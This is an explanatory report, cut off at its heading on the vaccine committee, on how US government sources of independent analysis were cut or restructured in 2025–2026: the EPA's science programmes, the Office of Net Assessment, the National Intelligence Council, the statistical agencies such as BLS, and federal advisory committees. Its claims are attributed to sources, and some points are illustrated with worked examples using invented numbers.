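The chemicals office had begun to move away from IRIS before the memo. In December 2025 it proposed to drop the programme's values for formaldehyde, though it still found that the chemical poses an unreasonable risk, according to Zaleski (2026), in *EPA Seeks Public Comment On Updated Formaldehyde Risk Assessment Under TSCA*. As outside scientific support, the office cited two federal advisory committees that had questioned whether those values met the law's scientific standards.

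New assessments are harder to count now that each programme office decides how to publish its own. The best indication comes from the chemicals office, whose risk evaluations go further than an IRIS assessment because they also cover exposure. National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the office published one final evaluation and three drafts in roughly the first half of 2026, and that a court has ordered it to complete ten final evaluations by 31 December. Outside scientists still review the office's work, and a panel met in August to discuss five chemicals. However, the EPA released its analysis in parts, so the panel could not review a full draft evaluation, which a commentary in Mondaq's *EPA Releases Draft Exposure Assessments For Trans‑1,2‑Dichloroethylene And 1,2‑Dichloropropane* (2026) calls regrettable.

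EPA scientists are also publishing less. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, an advocacy group, counted 61 peer-reviewed papers in 2026 up to early May, a pace of about 180 for the year, compared with 339 in all of 2024. Some of the 61 probably describe work from before the closure, since papers often appear long after the research. When the Republican chair of the House science committee asked Gwinn in June whether science at the EPA had improved or declined, she said it was too early to tell.

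Congress kept most of the EPA's science and technology funding. The president had requested $500.8 million for the account in fiscal 2026, a third less than the year before. Congress provided $744.2 million, a cut of 1.6%, according to CASA's *Congress Passes Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations*. The legislation also directed the agency to maintain enough staff to meet its legal obligations, including the 1981 requirement for a separate research programme. But negotiators had weakened a Senate committee's demand that the EPA stop the closure. The EPA gave notice of the closure three weeks after the bill became law. By mid-2026 congressional committees were considering cuts to the agency's funding for fiscal 2027.

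It is unclear whether the EPA uses AI for toxicity assessments. Neither Fotouhi's memo nor *Draft Opening Testimony* (Gwinn, 2026), prepared for the June hearing, mentions it, but programme offices may use AI for some of the work, such as searching the literature.

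## Which offices gave national security leaders a second opinion, and what became of them?

Most analysis of foreign armies and governments is secret, so presidents and defense secretaries can rarely ask outsiders to check it. They relied on a few small government offices that had no weapons programme or spy network of their own to defend. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment compared American military strength with that of rivals. The National Intelligence Council combined the views of the intelligence agencies, and a Pentagon testing office judged whether new weapons worked. Since March 2025 the administration has closed, shrunk or reorganised all three.

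### How a net assessment works

A net assessment is a long-range comparison of two sides' military strengths and weaknesses. Intelligence reports mostly describe the other side and budget plans describe one's own, so analysts writing a net assessment consider both to judge which side would have the advantage, in what kind of war, and how that is changing. A Pentagon directive quoted in *Department of Defense Key Officials* (Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office, 2026) required the office's director to compare the "standing, trends, and future prospects" of American forces with those of other countries.

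The office's best-known study covered the Cold War standoff in Central Europe. Eliot Cohen, a former State Department official, called the study "iconic" in an article that The New York Times (2025) quoted. The Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had more tanks there than NATO, but both sides would have brought in reinforcements, and the Americans would have had to ship much of theirs across the Atlantic.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why a count of forces was not enough. Suppose the attacker starts with 60 divisions and the defender with 30, and each can add 10 a week. If both begin on the same day, the attacker's advantage falls from 2 to 1 to 1.5 to 1 after three weeks, with 90 divisions against 60. If the defender hesitates for two weeks, it has only 40 divisions after those three weeks, and the attacker's advantage is 2.25 to 1. The outcome depends heavily on how soon the defender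 notices the threat and decides to act. An analyst also had to judge how well each side's crews were trained and whether Polish or Czechoslovak troops would fight for Moscow, which could not be learned from a table of forces or observed in an actual war between the two sides.

### The Pentagon's small office for long-range comparison

The Office of Net Assessment had about a dozen staff. It cost $10 million to $20 million a year, according to a New York Times passage quoted in the Joe.My.God. blog post *Hegseth Shutters Pentagon Office On Future Wars*. The higher figure is about one dollar in every 42,000 of the Pentagon's budget. Andrew Marshall, who ran the office from 1973 to 2015, told his staff they were there "to inform, not to please". They sent their findings straight to the Pentagon's senior leaders, so no other office could block or soften them.

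On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth disestablished the Office of Net Assessment. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* describes his memo, which moved the office's civilians to other Pentagon jobs, sent its military staff back to their services and ended its research contracts. The memo also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to plan how to rebuild the office in line with Hegseth's priorities. A Pentagon spokesman said the department remained committed to "rigorous, forward-looking strategic assessments".

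Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had criticised the office's contracts for years, welcomed its closure and called it "wasteful and ineffective". His best evidence concerns Stefan Halper, an academic who received about $1 million for four studies and was also an FBI informant on Trump's 2016 campaign. The Pentagon's inspector general found that Halper had not properly documented his research, and that the office had no proof he had made the trips or held the meetings he had proposed (Fox News, 2025). The contract paid a fixed price for the finished studies and did not require travel receipts. Adam Lovinger, an analyst in the office, complained in 2016 that one contractor had copied a study from a World Bank report.

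These failings would justify tighter control of contracts, and perhaps a new director, but they don't show that the staff's own assessments were poor. A more serious charge is that the office had stopped doing its main job. Fox News reports that it had produced no classified net assessments for years, and in February 2025 Grassley asked Hegseth for a list of those it had finished since 2007. There seems to be no public count, but if the office finished very few, its closure was a smaller loss than its reputation suggests.

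Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked in the office, defends it in CNAS's *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), an essay written for Foreign Affairs. In the 1990s, when most of Washington expected China to become a cooperative power, the office's analysts concluded that China's leaders wanted the means to overturn the American-led order. Krepinevich calls this prescient, and it is a good example of a small group resisting a consensus. But one success in fifty years of forecasts doesn't show how often the office was right. The New York Times notes that the office took on risky research that others in the Pentagon avoided, and that some of it produced no tangible or immediate results.

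An office like this can often be wrong and still be worth its cost. At $20 million a year, fifty years of work would cost $1 billion, less than half of what the Pentagon spends in a day. Improving one large weapons decision could repay that. But the same argument applies to any cheap office, so we still need evidence that this one improved such decisions.

The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it, reportedly with a smaller budget. Yet the Pentagon's list of key officials, updated in June 2026, still shows the office and its director's post as disestablished and names no successor. Both accounts could be right. The list isn't comprehensive, and its chapter on former positions also includes a privacy and civil liberties post that Hegseth demoted in October 2025. The restored office may therefore exist without a head of the old rank.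 If so, its analysts could have lost the direct access to the secretary that protected their independence. The Pentagon does not seem to have published the office's staffing or budget for late 2026, so outsiders can't tell how much of its work has resumed.

### How the intelligence agencies agree on an estimate

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies, including itself. Congress created it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because the agencies had failed to share what they knew. The National Intelligence Council is ODNI's senior group of analysts, most of them on loan from the CIA and other agencies. Each of the council's senior officers covers a region or a subject, such as Russia or cyber threats.

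The Council's most formal product is a National Intelligence Estimate. The responsible officer first sets out the questions, and one or more analysts write a draft that uses reporting from all the agencies. Representatives of the agencies then go through the draft together, often line by line, and argue over the wording and whether the evidence justifies high, moderate or low confidence in each judgment. An agency that can't accept a judgment can't veto the text, but it states its own view in a footnote or a separate passage. The heads of the agencies approve the final version.

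The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons shows why the dissents matter. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, and wrote that the evidence did not make a compelling case. After the invasion, inspectors found no such programme. A careful reader of the estimate could have seen that some specialists doubted the majority view, and why.

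The case also shows that agreement among agencies does not prove a claim. If ten agencies believe a claim because they all read the same informant's report, the claim still has only one source. The Council's officers have to find out where each claim came from and whether the sources are independent. That takes people who know the subject and do not work for the agency that supplied the claim.

### Fewer analysts

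On 20 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced "ODNI 2.0", a plan to cut her office by over 40% by the end of September and save more than $700 million a year (ODNI 2025). ODNI's accompanying *Fact Sheet* puts the reduction at nearly 50%.

The actual cut seems to have been smaller. Defense One's *ODNI to shrink further under new reorganization plan* (2025) reports that the office had slightly under 2,000 employees in January 2025 and about 1,500 that August, and would lose another 200, for a total cut of about 35%. Congressional aides put the staff at about 1,300 when Gabbard left in mid-June 2026, whereas a cut of over 40% would have left fewer than 1,200. The exact numbers are classified, so these figures are uncertain.

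President Trump then made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no national security experience, acting director of national intelligence. An official told Axios that Trump wanted Pulte to wind the office down as far as possible before a permanent director arrived (*Trump picks Jay Clayton for Director of National Intelligence*, 2026). In his first days, Pulte dismissed six people and sent 45 back to their home agencies, according to CBS News (*ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*).

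ODNI lost about 200 people between 1 June and late July, according to administration data given to Congress and reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. Some of them left before Gabbard did, so the number remaining was probably between 1,100 and 1,300. Congressional aides described the office as little more than half its original size, which suggests the lower end. Pulte announced a further 30% cut just before the Senate voted on his successor, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. It isn't clear whether that cut included the 200. If it didn't, fewer than 800 people may have been left.

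The National Intelligence Council lost about 20 people, including the senior officers responsible for analysis on Russia, China and Europe. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* reports that Will Ruger, who effectively led the Council, went on administrative leave, and that the post of principal deputy officer for Russia had been empty since 2025. Gabbard's plan had increased the Council's responsibilities by giving it part of the work of three centres, on foreign influence, weapons proliferation and cyber threats, because its staff already followed those subjects. That may have removed duplication in 2025, but it also meant that the later departures did more harm.

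Many critics of the administration accept that ODNI was too big. *Trump’s new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil* (Lillis, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) reports broad agreement on this in both parties. Steven Cash, a former CIA officer who leads a group of former officials opposed to Trump's policies, recalled that "the original idea was it would be very small", according to Michigan Public's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026). Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed limiting the office to 650 full-time staff.

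The government can keep its analysts when ODNI shrinks and still be less able to compare their conclusions. Most of the people Pulte removed in his first days went back to their own agencies, which may have gained a good China or Russia specialist. But an analyst at the CIA mainly develops the CIA's view, while the same person at the Council would weigh that view against other agencies' views.

The critics have a better argument about how Pulte and Gabbard chose the cuts. "They haven't really rethought the things it does, they've just fired people," Mike Casey, who used to lead ODNI's counterintelligence office, told Lillis and colleagues. Pulte did ask programme heads to rank their staff, and one source told CBS News that the first cuts were thoughtful and methodical. But ranking people does little to show which subjects the office can safely stop covering.

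The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of new weapons, provides better evidence of what happens when such an office shrinks. Hegseth ordered it to cut staff in May 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of weapons programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173, but there are now about 3.8 programmes for each civilian post, up from 3.0.

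GAO found that the changes had streamlined some of the testing office's processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Auditors have thus documented a loss of in-house judgment at the testing office, whereas the evidence on the National Intelligence Council is mostly headcounts and interviews. The Pentagon has also stopped publishing the office's test reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The Pentagon says that cuts to the office will save money, while critics expect costly mistakes.

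### Less work on the distant future

Offices that study the distant future are easy to close because no one misses their forecasts right away. Gabbard's plan abolished the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the National Intelligence Council that wrote a public report on global trends every four years. ODNI accused the group of pushing "a partisan political agenda". Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 report and decided that it violated professional standards and conflicted with all of the president's national security priorities.

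It would be reasonable to reject a draft for breaking professional standards, but not for conflicting with the president's priorities. A president who plans to spend less on a threat especially needs to know if analysts expect it to grow. The fact sheet gives no example of a broken standard, so readers can't tell whether the draft was badly argued or merely unwelcome. If the problem was the draft, Gabbard could have ordered a new one and kept the group.

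She also closed the External Research Council, which brought outside advisers into the Council's work. ODNI described its members as "politically appointed partisans". It was created only in late 2024, so there was little time to judge whether it was useful or biased. In the fact sheet, Gabbard also told IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, to work on near-term problems instead of long-term concepts that might never prove relevant. This is reasonable, since long-term research often fails and the agencies have urgent needs. But the instruction came five months after Hegseth closed the Office of Net Assessment, so several sources of long-range work shrank at about the same time.

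Other parts of the government, universities and think tanks still study the long term, but they may not fill the gap. Outsiders seldom have access to secret intelligence, and some of the think tanks had depended on the contracts that Hegseth cancelled. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, argues that closing the office turns the Pentagon towards short-term priorities and makes a miscalculation over China more likely. This is plausible, but it is a long-range forecast that events up to late 2026 cannot confirm.

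### The cost of an unwelcome finding

In May 2025 Gabbard dismissed the National Intelligence Council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Each had worked in intelligence for more than 25 years. A week earlier, in response to a public-records request, the government had released a Council memo which found that Venezuela's government was probably not directing Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. Trump had claimed the opposite when he invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law, to deport Venezuelans he accused of belonging to the gang.

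Gabbard's office told the news agency AP that the two officials had lost their jobs because they opposed the president, and that she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. The office gave no examples. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, replied that without evidence, analysts could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

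ODNI later gave a different reason, saying in an August fact sheet that Gabbard had removed the Council's former leaders for leaking classified information to reporters. The fact sheet doesn't name them but seems to refer to Collins and Langan-Riekhof. Leaking would justify dismissing them, and Gabbard may have had more than one reason. But the first statement was about their politics, and neither statement identified a mistake in the memo.

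New administrations often replace senior officials, as AP notes, and a director who believes analysts are slanting their work has a duty to act. If they are, removing them could make the remaining analysis more honest. So the case for the dismissals depends on evidence of slant. Gabbard's main attempt to provide it was a July 2025 report on Russian interference in elections, which she said showed that the agencies' public statements contradicted their internal assessments. Defense One found that the public statement matched the internal assessments.

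In August 2025 Gabbard also revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials, whom she accused of politicising their work. Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. Analysts who read about such cases can become more cautious without being ordered to, by lowering the confidence level of an awkward judgment or leaving a question unasked.

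A calculation with invented numbers shows what this would cost the president. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and analysts judge such claims correctly 80% of the time. If they report that the evidence supports the claim, it is then 80% likely to be true. Now suppose that fear of dismissal makes them turn half of their unwelcome findings into welcome ones. They would support the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false:

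probability that a supported claim is true = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

The president now learns much less from the same report, even if the analysts who wrote it were honest, because he can't tell honest agreement from agreement out of fear. More staff would not solve the problem if they all face the same pressure. Their errors would lean the same way, so combining their reports would not cancel the errors out.

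It isn't known how much of this has happened, because analysts leave no record of what they were too cautious to write, and the estimates are secret. Tim Weiner, a historian of the CIA, told Michigan Public that Trump's security chiefs would tell him "what he wants to know rather than what he needs to know". His prediction was about political appointees and isn't evidence of how analysts have behaved. A better test would compare how often agencies recorded a dissent, and how often the agreed view contradicted a public claim by the president, in estimates from before and after May 2025. The congressional intelligence committees could ask for those numbers without publishing the estimates.

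### ODNI under Jay Clayton

Jay Clayton, a former federal prosecutor and financial regulator, became director of national intelligence on 3 August 2026, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). He had told senators in July that ODNI should stay "fairly lean" and act like a company's board of directors, coordinating the agencies and settling their disputes but not running operations. When a senator asked him to restore the three centres that Gabbard had reduced, he promised only to assess whether they needed more resources, as MeriTalk's *Clayton Says ODNI Should Act as ‘Board of Directors’ Over Intel Community* reports.

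Clayton has since reversed some of his predecessors' decisions, according to a New York Times report from late October. He stopped a plan to build a private dining room in the space used by the head of the president's daily briefing. Palmer (2026) writes in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* that he also dismissed several officials, reassigned others and limited executive travel. Interfax's Russian summary of the same report, *NYT сообщила о реформах в Нацразведке США для восстановления традиционных функций*, adds that he resumed the office's analysis and coordination work and the briefings to Congress that had ended under Gabbard.

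He effectively disbanded a team that Gabbard had set up to declassify old intelligence files. The team had often clashed with the CIA, and some ODNI staff told the Times that it brought politics into intelligence. Its removal may reassure analysts that they can be candid, but they will have better evidence if the Council contradicts the president and its leaders keep their jobs.

The gains in coordination don't depend on restoring ODNI's former size, and Clayton said he wanted a lean office. It is less clear whether he has replaced the Council's senior officers for Russia, China and Europe, or given anyone the work of the Strategic Futures Group. His office may also have less influence than it once did. Lillis and colleagues reported when Clayton was confirmed that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, was already the president's main intelligence adviser in practice. The president may therefore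 hear first from the head of one of the agencies whose claims the Council is supposed to check.

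## What happened to the agencies that produce official statistics?

The government publishes statistics on jobs, prices, schools and much else, which anyone can use to check many claims about the economy. If a politician says a tax cut created jobs, or an AI summary of a report gives the wrong inflation rate, a reader can look up the official figure. Forecasters use the same figures to check last year's forecasts. According to the American Statistical Association's *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026), thirteen main agencies produce these statistics, which also help determine how the government divides hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

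An official statistic can be used to check an adviser's prediction only if it is precise enough. The first estimate of monthly job growth has a margin of error of about 130,000 jobs, so nobody can use an estimate of 50,000 to refute an adviser who predicted 150,000.

### How the monthly jobs figure is made

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) normally publishes its jobs report on the first Friday of the month. GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026) describes the two surveys behind it. The Census Bureau interviews households to estimate the unemployment rate. BLS estimates the number of jobs gained or lost by asking employers how many people were on their payrolls around the 12th of the month.

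BLS has to publish its first estimate before many employers have replied. In 2024, about 60% of replies had arrived by the first estimate and about 90% by the third, two months later. These shares probably leave out employers who never take part, since GAO puts the 2025 response rate for the whole sample at 42%.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how late replies can change the result. Suppose the employers who reply on time have increased their staff by 0.2%, and BLS assumes the others did the same. In a country with 100 million jobs, the first estimate is a gain of 200,000. Late replies then arrive, half as many as the first batch, from employers of similar size whose staff shrank by 0.1%:

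revised growth = (2 × 0.2% − 1 × 0.1%) / 3 = 0.1%

The gain is now 100,000. The estimate has halved although nobody made a mistake, because the late employers differed from the punctual ones.

Once a year BLS also compares the survey, which covers about 26% of jobs, with state unemployment insurance records, which cover about 97%. The resulting correction is called a benchmark revision. For July 2023, BLS first reported a gain of 187,000 jobs. Late replies changed this to 157,000 and then 236,000, and two benchmark revisions changed it to 184,000 and finally 148,000. All four later figures were within the first estimate's margin of error.

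Benchmark revisions can be large when the economy changes direction. BLS can't survey new businesses until it learns they exist, so it uses a model, built largely on past data, to estimate the net effect of business openings and closures on the number of jobs. BLS lowered its employment estimate for March 2024 by 0.4%, then the largest benchmark revision since 2009, and its estimate for March 2025 by 0.5%. It changed the model in February 2026 to reduce such errors.

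### The dismissal of the BLS commissioner

On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported weak job growth for July and lowered its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump dismissed the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and claimed the numbers were "rigged", according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. He gave no evidence. Economists across the political spectrum and former BLS commissioners disputed the claim, as Smith reports in *Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency*.

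The revisions were large, but BLS still met its accuracy goal for the year that included May and June 2025. The goal is for the third estimate to be within 0.1 percentage points (roughly 160,000 jobs) of the first in at least ten months out of twelve. Because the goal allows two misses a year, meeting it doesn't prove that the May and June revisions were normal.

Trump repeated the accusation in January 2026 and also complained that BLS had for years been releasing "VERY inaccurate numbers", according to Axios' *Trump taps BLS economist to lead the data agency* (2026). The accuracy complaint is easier to defend than the rigging one. GAO interviewed 14 experts about the jobs data, and most said large revisions can be a problem. One had started using three-month averages and private data to follow employment. Still, 12 of the 14 found the jobs report accurate enough for economic policy and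 business decisions, and the other two were neutral. GAO cautions that the group may not be representative.

William Wiatrowski, a long-serving BLS official, led the bureau for the next year as acting commissioner. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report while BLS reassessed its methods. The White House withdrew the nomination in September 2025. Trump then chose Brett Matsumoto, a specialist in price measurement who had joined BLS in 2015.

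At his Senate hearing in June 2026, Matsumoto said he did not believe the bureau's data had been fabricated, the Miami Herald reported. His statement carries weight because a nominee has strong reason not to contradict the president who chose him. The Senate confirmed him by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August (Mutikani 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). The narrow margin is weak evidence of what senators thought of him, since they voted on dozens of nominees at once. He took office on 11 August.

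### Staff and budgets

Every one of the 13 agencies has lost staff since January 2025. Pierson and colleagues give these figures for eight of them:

| Agency | Staff, fiscal 2024 | Staff, mid-2026 | Change in staff | Change in budget after inflation, fiscal 2009–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2,321 | 1,846 | −20% | −21% |
| Census Bureau | 13,232 | 10,683 | −19% | −9% |
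| Bureau of Economic Analysis | 473 | 374 | −21% | −15% |
| National Center for Health Statistics | 451 | 368 | −18% | −19% |
| Economic Research Service (agriculture) | 290 | 193 | −33% | −30% |
| National Agricultural Statistics Service | 800 | 484 | −40% | −24% |
| Social Security research office | 70 | 22 | −69% | −39% |
| National Center for Education Statistics | about 100 | 12 | −88% | −10% |

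The budget figures for the Census Bureau and the agricultural statistics service leave out their periodic censuses, and the figure for the education centre leaves out staff costs.

In December 2025 the American Statistical Association estimated that most of the agencies had lost 20% to 30% of their staff, according to Nextgov's *Federal statistical system needs help to meet its ‘basic mission’* (2025). That estimate relied largely on press reports and former employees. Newer data show that five agencies lost between 14% and 21% of their staff, while six lost a third or more. There are no public figures for the other two. Some of the decline predates the cuts, since the Census Bureau had already shrunk by about 2,100 people in the year to September 2024.

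The education centre lost the most. In March 2025 the Department of Education dismissed all but three of the centre's staff. The centre still runs the main national test of what pupils know. But of the 74 studies and data tools that the association tracks, only 13 are active as before and 9 continue in reduced form. Twenty-five are inactive, including studies of school crime, teachers and home schooling, and most of the rest had already finished. Congress provided $315 million for the centre's programmes in fiscal 2025, but as of spring 2026 the department and the White House budget office had agreed to spend only $154 million.

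Several agencies lack leaders as well as staff. In July 2026, 12 of the 36 leadership posts at BLS were vacant. The Census Bureau, which is preparing for the 2030 census, has had no permanent director since early 2025, and 18 of its 43 division and office heads were temporary. Seven agencies have resumed hiring, but this has barely begun to offset the losses.

Most agencies have kept to their publication schedules, though some have dropped products. The Bureau of Economic Analysis stopped regular work on four sets of accounts, including those for tourism and small business. The Bureau of Labor Statistics is moving its state figures on job openings from monthly to annual publication.

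The Energy Information Administration, which lost about a third of its staff, is the best evidence that a smaller agency can still do new work. It cancelled several reports, but it announced that its survey of energy use in factories would run every year instead of every four, and it was on track to complete 25 pilot studies by the end of September 2026. However, this output doesn't show whether the agency's statistics are as accurate as they were before the cuts.

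### Missing prices in the inflation rate

The consumer price index is the best-known measure of inflation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects roughly 100,000 prices of goods and services a month for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Price Index* (2025). In April 2025 BLS stopped collecting prices in Lincoln, Nebraska, and Provo, Utah, and in June it stopped in Buffalo, New York. It dropped about 15% of the sample, on average, in the other 72 areas. BLS told economists in an email that it had a "staffing shortage" and would keep the reductions in place until the hiring freeze ended, according to NewsNation's *Inflation data threatened by government hiring freeze as tariffs loom*.

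When a price is missing, BLS imputes it, which means estimating it from other prices. Suppose BLS has last month's price for a winter coat in Denver but not this month's. If it has prices for other coats in Denver, it uses home-cell imputation, which assumes the missing price changed by the same percentage as those did. If it has none, it can use prices for coats in other cities or for related clothing in Denver. This is different-cell imputation, as the investment firm Apollo defines it in *Significant increase in the share of alternate estimation in the CPI* (2025).

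If the Denver coat really costs $101 now and coats elsewhere have risen by 3%, different-cell imputation gives $103. This error matters little if other imputed prices are too low by similar amounts, because the errors cancel in a national average. They don't cancel if prices are rising faster where BLS still collects them than in the places it has dropped.

In February 2025 BLS used different-cell imputation for 9% of the prices it imputed. The share was 32% in July and 36% in August, at that time the highest since at least 2019, according to Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025). It reached 40% in December 2025 and again in February and April 2026. BLS's *Imputation source for the commodities and services price survey, percent* (2026) shows that it was 38% in October 2026.

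These are shares of imputed prices, not of all prices. If BLS imputed 10% of prices, a share of 38% would mean that about 4% of all prices came from a different item or place.

BLS tested the effect by recalculating past inflation without the three cities. Its *More information on CPI collection reductions* (2025) reports that annual inflation differed from the published figure by less than 0.01 percentage points on average. It was the same in 52 of 77 months, 0.1 points higher in 14 and 0.1 points lower in 11. This is reassuring about national inflation, because the errors went both ways. But the test seems to have left out the 15% cut in the other 72 areas, which affected far more of the country. BLS also did not measure the effect on inflation for individual cities or items, where there are fewer prices to average out the errors.

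The government shutdown caused a clearer error, because BLS could not collect prices for October 2025. For rents, BLS entered the last known figure, as if rents had not changed, although it acknowledged that this was "an unlikely economic reality". It surveys a different group of homes each month and returns to each group after six months, so it expected the error to last until April 2026. If rents were rising by 0.3% a month, the rent index would have been about 0.3% too low for half a year. BLS said that collecting the October prices later would have been costly and possibly inaccurate, and that it lacked the resources to collect two months of data in two weeks.

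### Response rates before the cuts

Response rates for the surveys behind the jobs report began falling long before 2025. GAO found that the household survey's rate fell from 87% in October 2015 to 69% in September 2025, and the employer survey's fell from 62% to 42%. Both dropped sharply when the COVID-19 pandemic began and never recovered. Agency budgets had also been falling for years. Nine agencies with comparable figures have lost an average of 19% of their purchasing power since 2009.

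Much of the loss of precision would probably have happened under any president. BLS expects fewer households to respond and relaxed its precision standard in April 2025. The survey now has to be precise enough to distinguish a monthly change of 0.3 percentage points in the unemployment rate from chance, up from 0.2.

The cuts make this decline harder to reverse. BLS and the Census Bureau plan to let households answer online from 2027, which could raise response rates and save money. Officials told GAO that tight funding, staff reductions and the shutdown had slowed the work and might delay the full introduction of the online option. The government also ended three advisory committees that BLS had consulted about such changes.

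Low response rates don't necessarily bias a figure upward or downward. Studies of the household survey found little bias in the unemployment rate, but they stop at 2021. BLS has studied the employer survey every year but hasn't published the results, because it had trouble matching survey replies to state records. It has commissioned a better study, and GAO recommended that it publish an assessment of how much non-response affects its figures and in which direction.

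Crop statistics have already caused problems for the people who use them. The agricultural statistics service's final figure for the area of corn harvested in 2025 differed so much from earlier estimates that the Department of Agriculture began a review. Commentators blamed staff cuts, the weather, changes in planting and farmers' reluctance to answer surveys. The response rate for the planting survey fell from 44% in March 2025 to 38% in March 2026. The service planned to send its June survey to about 35% more farmers.

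### The question of falsified figures

Smaller samples and cancelled products are well documented, but nobody has produced evidence that BLS falsified its figures, either before McEntarfer's dismissal or since. The Labor Department's inspector general began a review in September 2025 after BLS reduced its price collection and made a large downward revision to the jobs data. PYMNTS's *Labor Department Inspector General to Review Economic Data Collection and Reporting* reports that the review's stated focus was the difficulty of collecting and revising the data, so it was not a fraud investigation. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Department of Labor, Office of Inspector General Finds BLS Reduced Risk* (2026) describes a separate audit of three incidents in 2024 in which BLS released information improperly or too early. These were serious failings, because traders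 can profit from early access, but they don't suggest that the figures were false.

Some critics worry instead that BLS staff will now feel pressure to produce numbers the president likes. Heidi Shierholz, a former Labor Department economist who heads the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, thinks whistleblowers would expose any real meddling. She told Bloomberg Tax (*Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*) that lost public trust and withheld resources might do more damage in the long term.

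Political officials have openly intervened in the choice of one statistical method. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from protecting people's privacy by adding small random changes to published figures. The agencies may still withhold figures or combine them into broader groups. One argument for the order is that random changes make some local figures inexact. But Pierson and colleagues think the order undermines the agencies' legal authority to choose their own methods, and data users fear it will reduce the detail available about small areas.

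A further check on the disputed jobs figures is due in February 2027, when BLS should publish its benchmark revision for March 2026. That revision will cover the preceding 11 months, including May, June and July 2025, and will use records that states collect from nearly all employers. If BLS had understated job growth to embarrass the president, those records should show more jobs than it reported. An upward revision alone would not prove intent, because ordinary survey error could also cause one. The previous benchmark revision lowered the employment figure for March 2025, which BLS had overstated.

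## Which outside expert panels were ended or replaced?

Outside experts advised on much of the work described so far. They reviewed the EPA's drafts on fine particles, helped the statistical agencies plan their surveys, and contributed to intelligence work through ODNI's External Research Council. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, the government closed about 160 expert panels, roughly four times the usual number. It kept others but dismissed or replaced their members.

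### How an advisory committee works

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 because committees had multiplied and many worked out of public view. To set up a committee, an agency consults the General Services Administration, which oversees the system, and explains in writing why it can't get the advice elsewhere. It then files a charter that states the committee's task and the expertise its members need. A charter normally lasts two years. The membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and suited to the committee's functions. Most policy meetings are open, and the public may inspect the committee's papers. Agencies don't have to post those papers online. GAO asked Congress to require it, but Congress had not done so as of February 2026.

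The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. Working groups study the evidence and draft a recommendation, and the full committee votes on it. The CDC's director can adopt or reject the committee's recommendation. If the director adopts it, most private insurers must cover the vaccine. The committee has more direct power over one programme, because the law requires the government to use ACIP's own list when it buys vaccines for eligible children, according to a Federal Register (2026) notice.

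### How many panels closed

The best count comes from the government's committee database. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* found that the closures eliminated about 15% of all committees. That implies there were about 1,070 committees before the closures and, with only six new ones, about 910 in October 2025. Congress created more than 580 of them, and agencies can't close many of those on their own.

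The number of people affected is less clear. If the closed panels averaged 15 members, close to the size of several described here, about 2,400 people lost their seats.

| What happened | Where |
|---|---|
| Ended | Health and Human Services (77, over a quarter of its panels), National Science Foundation (14 of 52), Commerce (14), NASA (6 of 11), Energy (6, merged into one) |
| Lost all members | About a dozen Homeland Security panels, as of October 2025; the National Science Board, in April 2026 |
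| Given new members | The vaccine committee, the federal autism committee, two EPA science boards, the Homeland Security Advisory Council |

Most of the figures for science agencies come from a Nature analysis, reprinted in Scientific American as *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. The analysis also found that the health department held 91 open committee meetings in 2025, compared with an average of 255 a year over the previous ten years. Food and Drug Administration committees met on 15 days in 2025, down from 41 in 2024, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen.

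### The vaccine committee

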